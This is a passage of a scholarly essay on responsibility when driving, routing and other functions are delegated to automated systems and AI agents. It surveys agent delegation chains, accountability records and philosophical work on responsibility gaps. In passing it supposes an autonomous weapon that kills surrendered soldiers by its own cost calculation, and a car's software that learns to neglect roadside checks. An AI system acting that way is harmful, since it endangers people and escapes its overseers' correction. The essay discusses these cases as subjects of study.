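In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the HAVEit software could increase its share of control and brake. The driver could still override it, despite being unable to use that power well. This broke the rule that authority should not exceed ability, but the designers accepted it because regulations required drivers to be able to override the automation.

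In simulator and vehicle tests, drivers understood and accepted handovers triggered by their own drowsiness. The results do not show whether drivers who had stopped paying attention could prevent an accident. Flemisch and colleagues report in their 2019 paper that most of the delay in a takeover comes from regaining awareness of the surroundings, and only part from moving hands and feet back to the controls. They suggest letting the driver and the machine steer together through the same wheel, so that the driver can feel what the machine is doing and already has some awareness of the situation when taking over.

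Under the HAVEit rules, the example car's warning was only a request. The user still had not taken over two seconds before impact, so the software should have kept control and braked as hard as it could.

The test works better for assigning duties in advance than for judging people afterwards. If it were applied only to the moment of a crash, it would excuse a drunk driver, whose ability is low because of the drinking. If the user of the example car had fallen asleep after ignoring several reminders to watch the road, being unable to brake would be a poor excuse. The test also doesn't determine who should take on the responsibility that the user cannot fairly bear. The designers assign the R before the car is sold, and a court may later reassign it, regardless of how the traffic code classifies the person in the seat.

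### Delegation among AI agents

Function allocation began with people dividing work between themselves and a machine. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can now also delegate to one another. Suppose the fleet company had let such agents choose its roads. Its scheduling agent sends cars out for the evening and delegates routing to another company's agent, with instructions to keep them on roads with street lighting. The routing agent relies on a third company's map agent to identify those roads. The map agent's data are out of date, so the car ends up on the dark road where it hits the cyclist.

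*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, proposes rules for such chains. The paper defines delegation as transferring authority and accountability as well as splitting up a task. Under its rules, each agent passes on less authority than it has but stays accountable for the whole task it accepted.

#### Passing authority down

An agent that delegates part of its task may pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The scheduling agent might be able to read bookings and redirect cars. It would give the routing agent the start and end points of each trip, and the map agent would receive only a list of streets. If someone hijacked the map agent, they could return false data but could not redirect a car themselves. Suspicious behaviour by an agent, or a sudden drop in its reputation score, would cancel its permissions all along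 the chain.

Permissions can also expire. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and authorises it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She remains the accountable owner after the permission ends.

#### Passing accountability up

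Tomašev and colleagues do not let agents excuse themselves by blaming a subcontractor. If the map agent's mistake causes the fleet company a loss, the scheduling agent's claim is against the routing agent, which can then claim against the map agent. Each agent therefore has to check the work of the one directly below it:

1. The map agent returns its list of lit roads with a digital signature.
2. The routing agent checks the list, chooses the roads, and signs a report on both.
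3. The scheduling agent checks the chosen roads and the signatures, but does not inspect the map agent itself.

Delegation works only if every task has a result that someone can check. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until each part has such a result. For example, "find a safe road" is too vague to check, but if the task were "find a road with working street lights", an agent could check the result against the local authority's maintenance records.

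A long chain can still produce what they call an accountability vacuum, because the person at the top cannot reasonably audit an agent five steps away. Their remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. The routing agent would have to guarantee its roads or ask the fleet manager to approve them.

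If agents ask for approval too often, people may start approving requests without reading them, and could then be blamed for decisions they never really made. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore have agents interrupt people only for uncertain or high-stakes decisions. They also worry that agents tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter, which lets a small misunderstanding pass through the whole chain unchallenged, so they want agents to question ambiguous requests. To preserve human skills, they suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to spend part of each shift on manual control.

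The proposal does not settle who ultimately pays. Software itself cannot be liable, so a claim against the routing agent must be made against its owner or against funds set aside for the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a stake before they start work, which they would lose if a panel upheld a complaint. But these arrangements depend on contracts between the parties in the chain, and the injured cyclist has no contract with any of them.

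#### Why tracing responsibility is still unsolved

Existing systems do not keep the records these rules require. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no system in production can establish who authorised the final action and who is responsible for it. Narrowing permissions at each step and having both sides sign each handover would help, but as of April 2026 both were still only proposals or prototypes.

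*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one agent asks a second to do a task, and the second uses an outside tool that retrieves sensitive data. The log records that the second agent used the tool, but not that the first agent had started the task. The paper proposes measuring such gaps by the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the full chain of steps, and by the average number of steps they can recover.

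Complete records would still leave the question of how to divide responsibility along the chain. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formula. Each handover has a degree of delegation, α, between 0 (the delegator keeps all control) and 1 (it passes everything on). For a chain of *k* agents, the accountability weights are:

*w*ⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁) for every agent before the last

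*w*ₖ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₖ for the last agent

Suppose the fleet company delegates to its scheduling agent with a degree of 0.8, and the next two handovers each have a degree of 0.5. The scheduling agent gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the routing and map agents get 0.2 each. According to the paper, the weights always add up to one, but here they add up to 0.8. In general they add up to α₁, the degree of the first delegation, because the formula omits the share kept by whoever started the chain. The missing 0.2 belongs to the fleet company, which is the only party here that can be held responsible.

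The formula also conflicts with Tomašev and colleagues' rule. It gives an agent that passes on its entire task a weight of zero, so a careless agent could avoid accountability by delegating everything. Under their rule, that agent would remain accountable for the whole task. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, is closer to their rule. In its example, a logistics agent must book freight below a maximum fee, and an agent three links down the chain exceeds it. RAILS would link the record of each obligation to the next and grade each agent on its choice of delegate and the terms it set.

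These proposals mostly track who gave permission to whom, not who caused the result. *Auditable Agents* describes causation as largely unsolved, especially when several agents produce an outcome together and investigators have to reconstruct a network of interactions instead of a single chain. In the car example, the scheduling agent might have kept cars out late to meet demand, the routing agent might have favored short routes, and the map agent might have used last year's lighting data. Even if all three had stayed within their permissions and signed accurate reports of their actions, investigators would still have to work out how much each had contributed to the cyclist's injury.

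## How delegating a function can leave no one responsible

Better records would help investigators find out who contributed to an accident, but everyone they found might still have a good excuse. If it still seems that someone should be responsible, there is a responsibility gap. Some philosophers trace such gaps to machines that learn or choose for themselves, and others to the way groups of people divide their work.

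### Machines that learn in use

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied the term to machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so its maker and operator can neither predict nor control some of what it does.
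3. They are therefore not responsible for those actions.
4. The machine is not responsible either, which Matthias takes for granted.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions, even when they do harm that seems to call for a responsible person.

Most of the paper defends step 2. One example is an elevator system that learns a building's traffic by trial and error. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since installation. Even a proof that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum would not guarantee a short wait for any particular ride. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the system has to try things to find out what works.

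Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error. In an expert system, which reasons from written rules, people can still inspect the rules. With a neural network, they can only run tests, and the results go out of date if the network keeps learning. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program. Human supervision does not always restore control. For example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is useful because no pathologist is available to check its results.

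The argument works only if premise 1 requires control over the particular action that did the harm. If control over the decision to use the machine is enough, step 3 does not follow. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". Vallor and Vierkant (2024) write in *Find the Gap* that the most obvious reply to Matthias is the one Johnson gave about malicious code that learns: whoever deploys a "predictably unpredictable" machine is responsible for the harm it does.

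Matthias also needs to distinguish a responsibility gap from an ordinary accident. In another of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. The difference seems to be that learning machines make such failures a normal part of traffic control, medicine and home life. He thinks people cannot avoid the problem by giving up these machines, because simpler programs could not do the work.

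The argument applies to the example car only if its software keeps learning after the car is sold. If the software no longer changes after the sale, more testing at night would probably have revealed the problem. But each car could instead adjust itself to the roads it drives, and this one could have begun to check the roadside less often after months of empty evening roads. If nobody could have foreseen that, the manufacturer has the same excuse as the elevator company.

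### A weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not made a mistake. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to put on trial:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the people killed in it.
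2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent. An autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, and they may have warned the buyer about this.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because orders influence the weapon's choices but do not determine them.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because a responsible agent must be capable of being punished, and the weapon cannot suffer.
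5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on the weapon being autonomous in a strong sense, with something like ends of its own. Unpredictability alone is not enough, because an officer who orders an artillery attack accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Sparrow applies the same reasoning to today's weapons.

Sparrow explains the stronger sense by comparing the weapon to a child soldier. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the commander does not control the child's choice, and the child is too young to be fully responsible for it. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. His argument therefore relies less on unpredictability than Matthias's does.

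Premise 4 relies on a theory of punishment. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, confining it or destroying it, but holds that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A robot that could suffer like this would be a moral person. Its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

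Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem at first. But Sparrow expects air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and when a computer tells friend from foe, the pilot's decision already depends on it.

Premise 1 rules out using a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for what it does to its victims, though it allows for occasional accidents. Road traffic has no obvious equivalent, since people accept that some collisions are nobody's fault. The example car is also far from having ends of its own.

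### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are both concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call a gap in blame the culpability gap and add three other responsibility gaps. The table shows how each could arise with the example car.

| Gap | What is missing | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The software learned a bad habit that nobody could have foreseen |
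| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part in what happened | Neither the user nor the engineers can tell the cyclist why the car reacted late |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The city licensed the car using a contractor's secret safety score |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The engineers think that safety at night is the fleet company's concern |

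Any of these gaps can occur alone. If engineers work out afterwards exactly why the car reacted late, they may still deserve no blame, because they could not have known in advance. If the car brakes sharply on an empty road and nobody can explain why, there is a gap in moral accountability but no harm to blame anyone for. The contractor may understand its safety score perfectly but refuse to disclose it, so only the city is unable to answer for its decision. If the engineers should have considered night driving but didn't, there was a gap in active responsibility before the accident but no culpability gap after it, because they are to blame.

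The gaps can also cause one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and that having to answer questions makes people more aware of how they affect others.

Making someone pay does not close a culpability gap. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, warn that people supervising intelligent systems may be legally liable without being able to steer them effectively. The user of the example car was in this position during the last two seconds.

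### Many hands

Organisations could leave no one to blame long before machine learning existed. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results.

Many people also contribute to how an automated car behaves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include even the other drivers whose trips provide data and the agencies that license drivers. Suppose a supplier reports that its camera loses a little contrast at night. The manufacturer's engineers allow for this but assume lit streets, and the fleet manager assumes that a licensed car can use any public road. Each assumption might be reasonable given what that person knew, but together they result in the car driving on an unlit road where it cannot detect a cyclist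 in time.

This problem of many hands can occur without the learning problem Matthias describes, and vice versa. Only the problem of many hands would remain if the same companies shared the work but the software were fixed and fully understood, while a car that kept learning would still pose the learning problem even if one engineer built, owned and supervised it. Real cases can involve both, and AI can make the older problem of many hands worse by adding contributors whose shares are hard to prove, as Hilbert noted.

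When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find who is responsible, or nobody may be responsible at all. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) contrast this "problem of many hands", described by Thompson, with what Philip Pettit calls the "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. They think that both Thompson and Pettit reach their conclusions too quickly.

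### A vote that nobody wanted

Pettit's main example is a paradox of voting. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, illustrate it with a committee that decides whether to interview a job candidate. The same pattern could arise at the fleet company. Suppose three managers will run the car after dark only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions:

| Manager | Are the sensors good enough? | Are the roads safe enough? | Are users alert enough? | Own conclusion |
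|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Do not run it |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Do not run it |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Do not run it |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Run it** |

All three managers think the car should stay in the garage, but the procedure sends it out. Pettit would say none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees call such a case a responsibility void.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) use three conditions for responsibility: the person must be able to act autonomously, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. The dispute is over whether voting against one's own opinion is a reasonable alternative. If the managers had to answer each question honestly, they had no other option. If they could vote strategically, manager A could have kept the car off the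 road by also voting no on the roads, and all three managers are responsible. Braham and van Hees think strategic voting is reasonable, so they find no responsibility void in this case.

Duijf and Van De Putte confirm this result, but show that other procedures can produce voids even when members may vote strategically. By their test, members are not responsible for a decision if they did everything they could to avoid it. A member has done so if no other vote would have worked at least as well whatever the others did, and better in some cases.

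In one example, three experts vote on whether a farm policy would create inequality, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy only if the majority sees no inequality and gives the same answer to the other two questions. All three experts say that the policy would not create inequality and would produce a surplus, but that society doesn't need one, so the government rejects the policy.

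Suppose the rejection was a mistake. An expert who wanted to prevent it could have denied that there would be a surplus. But if one colleague had answered no, yes, yes and the other had answered no, no, yes, that denial would have caused the rejection. Every alternative vote has a similar drawback, so none of the experts is responsible.

The procedures differ in how an answer affects the decision. In the fleet company's vote, a yes can only help to send the car out, so a manager who opposes night driving knows to vote no. In the farm vote, a yes on the surplus helps the policy in some cases and harms it in others. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids cannot occur if each answer always affects the decision in the same direction.

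Preventing voids has a drawback that Braham and van Hees call *fragmentation*, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally among Ben and Alice, who study social choice, and Charlie, an econometrician, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man. For a member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round.

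Braham and van Hees prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, a procedure can avoid both voids and fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, which they say could let "culpable managers off the hook" in cases such as the Volkswagen scandal.

### Taking decisions in order

A manufacturer decides what to sell before a fleet company decides where to run it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies decisions of this kind, in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and knows the earlier choices. Jiang and Naumov count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If no agent is responsible, there is a responsibility gap. If two or more are responsible, there is diffusion,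 which lets each blame the others. For example, if fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, both are responsible because either could have saved the fish by not polluting.

The order in which people make decisions can affect who is responsible. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. They choose their costumes independently, arrive in red, white and blue, and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible and there is a gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible if neither does, which is diffusion. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible if the team fails.

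Changing the order in which agents decide does not always close a responsibility gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent. Neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, whoever decided first, so the gap remains. Changing the order also cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists when the agents act simultaneously.

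Jiang and Naumov's main results concern how hard it is to check a procedure for these faults when it is written as a logical formula:

- **Gaps.** For every bad sequence of choices, one must find an agent with an alternative that would have worked for every later choice by the others. This "for every, there is, for every" pattern makes the problem Π₃-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems of that form.
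- **Diffusion.** For every bad sequence and every pair of agents, one must find later choices showing that at least one of the two could not have guaranteed a good outcome. This problem is Π₂-complete, one level lower.
- **Both at once.** Checking that a procedure has neither fault is also only Π₂-complete, although one might expect it to be as hard as checking for gaps alone.

No efficient general method exists for any of these problems unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. People can check small procedures by hand. A program can check efficiently for gaps if it is given a list of every possible sequence of choices, but that list can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

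These results concern who could have prevented an outcome, and philosophers dispute whether blame requires that ability. Jiang and Naumov take their test from a principle that Frankfurt stated but argued against, using thought experiments such as the man with the device in his brain. The test is also stricter than the one Braham and van Hees use. In the clemency case, the board and the governor could each have made the execution less likely by supporting the prisoner, so under Braham and van Hees's conditions both are responsible and there is no gap.

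Suppose the example car stays off dark roads only if the manufacturer and the fleet company both ask for this, and neither does. Neither company is responsible for the cyclist's injury under Jiang and Naumov's test, but both are under Braham and van Hees's test.

### A gap in control

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist and argue that the real problem is machines whose risks are morally unacceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) extend this proposal to organisations, which can also act in ways that none of their members directly supported.

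They distinguish causal control, which is bringing something about, from moral control, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A *control gap* is a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or at least imitate. In the example, the software set the car's speed and direction on the unlit road. A careful driver would have slowed down in case someone was there unseen. The software could not recognise this reason, and nobody had programmed it to behave as if it could.

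A control gap can exist without an accident. The example car had one from its first trip after dark, because it exposed people to a risk they should not have had to bear. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a "duty of moral control" to close such gaps until the remaining risk is acceptable. That duty would have given the manufacturer and the fleet company a reason to act months before the collision raised the question of blame.

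The proposal is less helpful after an accident that nobody could have foreseen. If the car had learned to neglect the roadside without anyone noticing, its makers might not have known of a control gap to close. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would then either call the collision a blameless accident or look for someone indirectly to blame because of an earlier choice. Their argument against responsibility gaps also covers only blame. Even if it succeeds, a city that cannot explain why it licensed the car still has a gap in public accountability.

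## Whether the gap is real and who could fill it

Philosophers have responded to responsibility gaps in at least seven ways, from denying that they exist to welcoming some of them. To compare the responses, consider the version of the example car whose software kept learning after the sale and began to check the roadside less often, which no engineer had reason to expect. Suppose also that nobody was careless. The manufacturer tested the software thoroughly at night, the fleet company used only the roads the manufacturer recommended, and the user was watching the road. The accident is the same as before.

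### Is anyone missing?

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) argues that no responsibility is missing in such cases. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the argument as a dilemma. If investigators can trace responsibility to a person, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then there is no fitting target, and people who demand one are mistaken. In that case, the cyclist would be in the same position as someone hit by a falling branch.

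Matthias and Sparrow could accept all of this except the last step. They agree that there is no fitting target for blame, and that is what troubles them. A demand can be legitimate even if nobody can meet it, such as a lender's demand for repayment after the borrower dies penniless. Tigard could reply that the borrower took out the loan, whereas nobody in the car's case did anything to deserve the cyclist's blame.

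Tigard also thinks that existing practices can cope with unpredictable machines. As Vallor and Vierkant report, he points out that people already have ways of dealing with dogs that bite, although dogs are not responsible for what they do. People could likewise demand that a machine do better in future, or take action against its designers. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) objects that debugging a neural network does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. Action against the designers might stop them, but it should cover only harm that the network caused, and it is hard to establish whether the network caused a harm when nobody can see how it works.

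Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about such gaps to explain when they occur and why they matter, though he does not deny that they exist. By his definition, there is a gap when a machine's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the machine did. An engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is to blame if it injures bystanders. A gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then asks what human behaviour would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage, but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

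The manufacturer's behaviour is not an example of a gap, because a careful company that sold ordinary brakes with an undetectable flaw would be just as blameless. It is better to compare the software with the driver it replaced. A driver who stopped checking the roadside because the last few months had been quiet would be at fault for hitting the cyclist, and nobody has taken over that driver's responsibility. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines gaps by this kind of comparison. Königs objects that it is unclear which human to imagine, since some drivers would have an excuse. But the obvious comparison is with a driver who did what the software did, for the same reason, and that driver would have no excuse. At least by Himmelreich's definition, the car's failure seems to leave a real gap.

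Königs is more persuasive when he asks why gaps matter. He argues that a gap need not weaken the incentive to take care, as is usually feared, because it excuses only people who took care. The manufacturer would still have good reason to test its software. Königs also questions whether it is always unjust to make people pay for harm they caused blamelessly, so the cyclist might still have a claim to compensation. Sparrow was also concerned about respect, arguing that an army that kills people when no one can answer for their deaths treats them as vermin. Königs replies that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them.

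Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity must be bad for someone. The dispute is mostly about the word "gap", since Königs says in a footnote that if the word implied a problem, he would claim that gaps do not exist.

Champagne also objects that nobody can take proper care with a truly autonomous robot, because nobody can foresee what it will decide. This objection would apply to robots with something like free will, which Champagne says nobody has built yet. With present machines, a manufacturer can reduce risks that it cannot predict in detail, for example by limiting a car's speed at night. Königs concedes that it is hard to say how much care is enough with such new technology, and that people will sometimes get more or less blame than they deserve.

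### The people in charge

Another response is to look for whoever was in charge of the machine. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that automated cars have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but denies that they act on their own. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) reconstructs the argument in steps:

1. Present AI systems pursue goals according to rules, under the supervision of someone who can stop them or take control.
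2. An agent supervised in this way is acting together with its supervisor, not alone.
3. To find out who is responsible for what the machine does, one should therefore look at how the people and the machine work together.

*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to Nyholm, describes the partnership between people and the car as a hierarchy in which the car may do most of the work, but people set its goals. Danaher compares this to the way people can be responsible for what their subordinates do without controlling every movement, and others have made the same comparison with trained animals.

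In the example, three parties have some claim to be the supervisor: the user, who started the trip and watched the road; the fleet company, which chose the route's limits; and the manufacturer, which maintained the software. Vallor and Vierkant cite the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs's objection that contributions may be so small and scattered that punishing any individual would be unjust. The comparison with subordinates also has a weakness. If a well-supervised employee does something reckless that no manager could have foreseen, the manager may be blameless but the employee is still to blame, whereas if software takes the employee's place, there may be nobody to blame.

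Nyholm allows for this, concluding only that there is much *less* room for justified worries about gaps. Those who supervise a machine also have duties after an accident. Even a blameless manufacturer should find out what its software had learned, correct it and warn other owners.

Radanliev also keeps responsibility with people, but reaches that conclusion by comparing AI with much older artificial agents. Talos, the mechanical guardian of Greek myth, had one fatal weak point. The Golem of Jewish folklore was a clay protector that its makers could deactivate. Radanliev examines what authority people gave each agent, how they could stop it, and how it failed. He concludes that the ethical risk comes from people shifting their responsibility onto artefacts, rather than from the artefacts' autonomy.

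The question about authority is the most useful one in the case of the car. The manufacturer allowed the software to steer and to change, without approval, how often it checked the roadside. It might have been reasonable to let the software steer but require approval for changes to the roadside checks.

Radanliev chose his examples for how clearly they show the parts of a pattern, so they illustrate the pattern but cannot test it. Authorising a machine also does not give people the knowledge and control that Matthias thinks blame requires, and Radanliev accepts that opacity and limited control complicate matters. His conclusion is more convincing as a proposal that institutions should decide who will answer for a machine before it goes into use, and give those people a way to intervene.

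### Could the machine have a share?

Christian List, a philosopher known for work on group agency, compares AI systems with organisations. People hold companies responsible although a company is not a human being. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (2018) explains the underlying idea, from List's frequent co-author Philip Pettit, that a group can have beliefs and intentions that are not simply the sum of its members'. If the group itself can be responsible in a case of "no hands", then responsibility does not require a human mind, and some AI systems might also qualify. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) points out that such a system would fill the gap.

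The comparison omits that a company, unlike software, consists partly of people, who can read the cyclist's complaint, feel ashamed and change what the company does. *Moral zombies* (2021) bases moral responsibility on the capacities to govern oneself and respond to reasons, and denies that algorithms are moral agents. The car in the example had stopped checking the roadside and had no understanding of why a driver ought to check it.

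*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) offers a partial reply. People cannot observe one another's minds, so in practice they judge responsibility by behaviour. Some robots could in principle pass the same test, although the paper sets a higher standard for full moral autonomy. The driving software would fail even the behavioural test because it cannot respond to criticism.

The law can treat machines as legal subjects without deciding whether they are moral agents. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, find that nothing about the nature of present machines requires this, but think a limited legal personality might sometimes be useful, for example to keep certain assets separate. A fund held in a car's name could then help to compensate an injured cyclist.

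In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a social role that encourages good behaviour and discourages bad. This lets them avoid the question of whether a machine has a mind. People would be responsible for designing, overseeing and updating an AI system, and the system for carrying out its tasks ethically.

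Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues describe a proposal by Basti and Vitiello for building such a system. During training, ethical constraints would limit what the system may optimise. A trading program, for example, could pursue profit only if the money came from acceptable sources. Before acting, the system would also use a logic of obligation and permission to assess its decision. Because machines can act too fast for people to supervise, Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues suggest having other AI systems monitor them and alert a human operator.

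By this account, the car was responsible for watching the roadside, failed to do so, and would be retrained. But Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues also say that ultimate responsibility stays with the people who create, deploy and regulate such systems, so the car's share does not relieve anyone else of theirs. The car's share also comes close to what Porter and colleagues would call a task instead of a duty. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues could accept that, since they think the aim should be better behaviour in future. A monitor that noticed the car's new habit would have protected the cyclist whether or not the car was responsible in any deeper sense.

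### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Even if nobody is responsible at first, someone might still become responsible. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that gaps exist and asks whether people could close them through a speech act, such as saying "I take responsibility for this." The manufacturer's chief engineer could say this to the cyclist. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024), Kiener means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify what was done. The engineer would therefore owe the cyclist answers but would not have to pretend to be guilty.

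Vallor and Vierkant object that this does not fully address why it matters who takes responsibility. The manufacturer could pay a junior employee to accept it, which would hardly satisfy the cyclist. Nothing compels anyone to volunteer, either. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have suggested that a person could instead accept blame in advance. Champagne thinks the timing matters because developers can excuse themselves once a robot has been released. A chief engineer who had to accept responsibility before the car went on sale would also have a strong personal reason to limit what its software could learn.

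Other proposals do not depend on volunteers. Trystan Goetze proposes vicarious responsibility, which means answering for what someone or something else has done, as an employer sometimes does for an employee. The manufacturer would answer for its car because of its relationship to the car, whether or not the company had made a mistake. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) classes this proposal among solutions to the legal side of the problem.

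Luciano Floridi spreads responsibility more widely. In a passage quoted by Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi observe that the effects of AI often result from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware. They call this distributed agency and conclude that it brings "distributed responsibility". Floridi argues elsewhere that everyone who helped cause an outcome should be responsible for it by default, whatever they intended. This resembles strict liability in law, under which a party can owe damages without being at fault.

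Under Floridi's proposal, the cyclist would always have someone to turn to, but the user, who did nothing wrong and had two seconds to react, would share responsibility with the manufacturer. Everyone held responsible would have a reason to prevent the next accident, though people who cannot affect the software could do little about it. Sharing responsibility without fault this widely may be fair if it means only a duty to help put things right, but blaming everyone would be much harder to justify.

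*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) makes a similar proposal for medicine. It argues that refusing to use AI systems that outperform doctors would be too harmful to patients, so the people who design and use these systems should share responsibility for what the systems do.

### Leaving some choices to a machine

Danaher thinks it is sometimes better not to fill a gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision sacrifices one of them. In his example, a doctor can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices, each of which he thinks has drawbacks. They may persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic (illusionism), pass it to someone else (delegation), or make it themselves and accept the consequences (responsibilisation).

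Delegating a decision to another person moves the burden of deciding onto that person. A machine does not suffer from having decided, so delegating to it may cause less suffering. But a doctor who delegates to a machine gets little relief if she remains fully responsible for whatever it decides. To get the benefit, people have to accept that in some cases nobody is responsible.

Some philosophers deny that tragic choices exist. One argument is that people cannot have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients. Another is that a calculation, such as the number of healthy years each patient would gain, shows which duty is stronger. Danaher replies that the conflict still feels real. Someone who gives to a deworming charity because it does more good per dollar may still think about the homeless people who could have used the money. This shows that people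 regret such choices, but not that they failed a duty. Danaher may not need to show that they did, because the regret is a burden even if it is mistaken.

A more practical difficulty is that someone has to design the machine. If engineers program a car to protect either its passengers or the pedestrians in an unavoidable crash, they have made the tragic choice themselves, months before it happens and for thousands of cars. Danaher acknowledges that some designs make the burden of such choices heavier.

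He also claims only that some gaps are welcome, and the one in the example is not a good candidate. The software stopped checking the roadside, but it could have checked both the roadside and the road ahead without sacrificing anyone, so there was no tragic choice for the user or the manufacturer to escape.

### Vulnerability to the people harmed

Vallor and Vierkant argue that the debate has focused too much on knowledge and control, because people often lack these too. They cite experiments in which cues that people did not consciously notice affected their choices. In one, national flags led participants to vote for more centrist parties. Researchers dispute whether such results can be reproduced and how much they matter outside the laboratory. People also invent reasons for their actions without realising it. But others still hold them responsible, so a lack of knowledge or control cannot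 be what makes machines special.

Vallor and Vierkant draw on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer to justify holding people responsible despite these failings. Vargas and McGeer think the practice is justified because it helps people become more responsible over time. A driver who has to face an injured cyclist, for instance, may learn to look more carefully. This works only if the cyclist's reaction can affect the driver.

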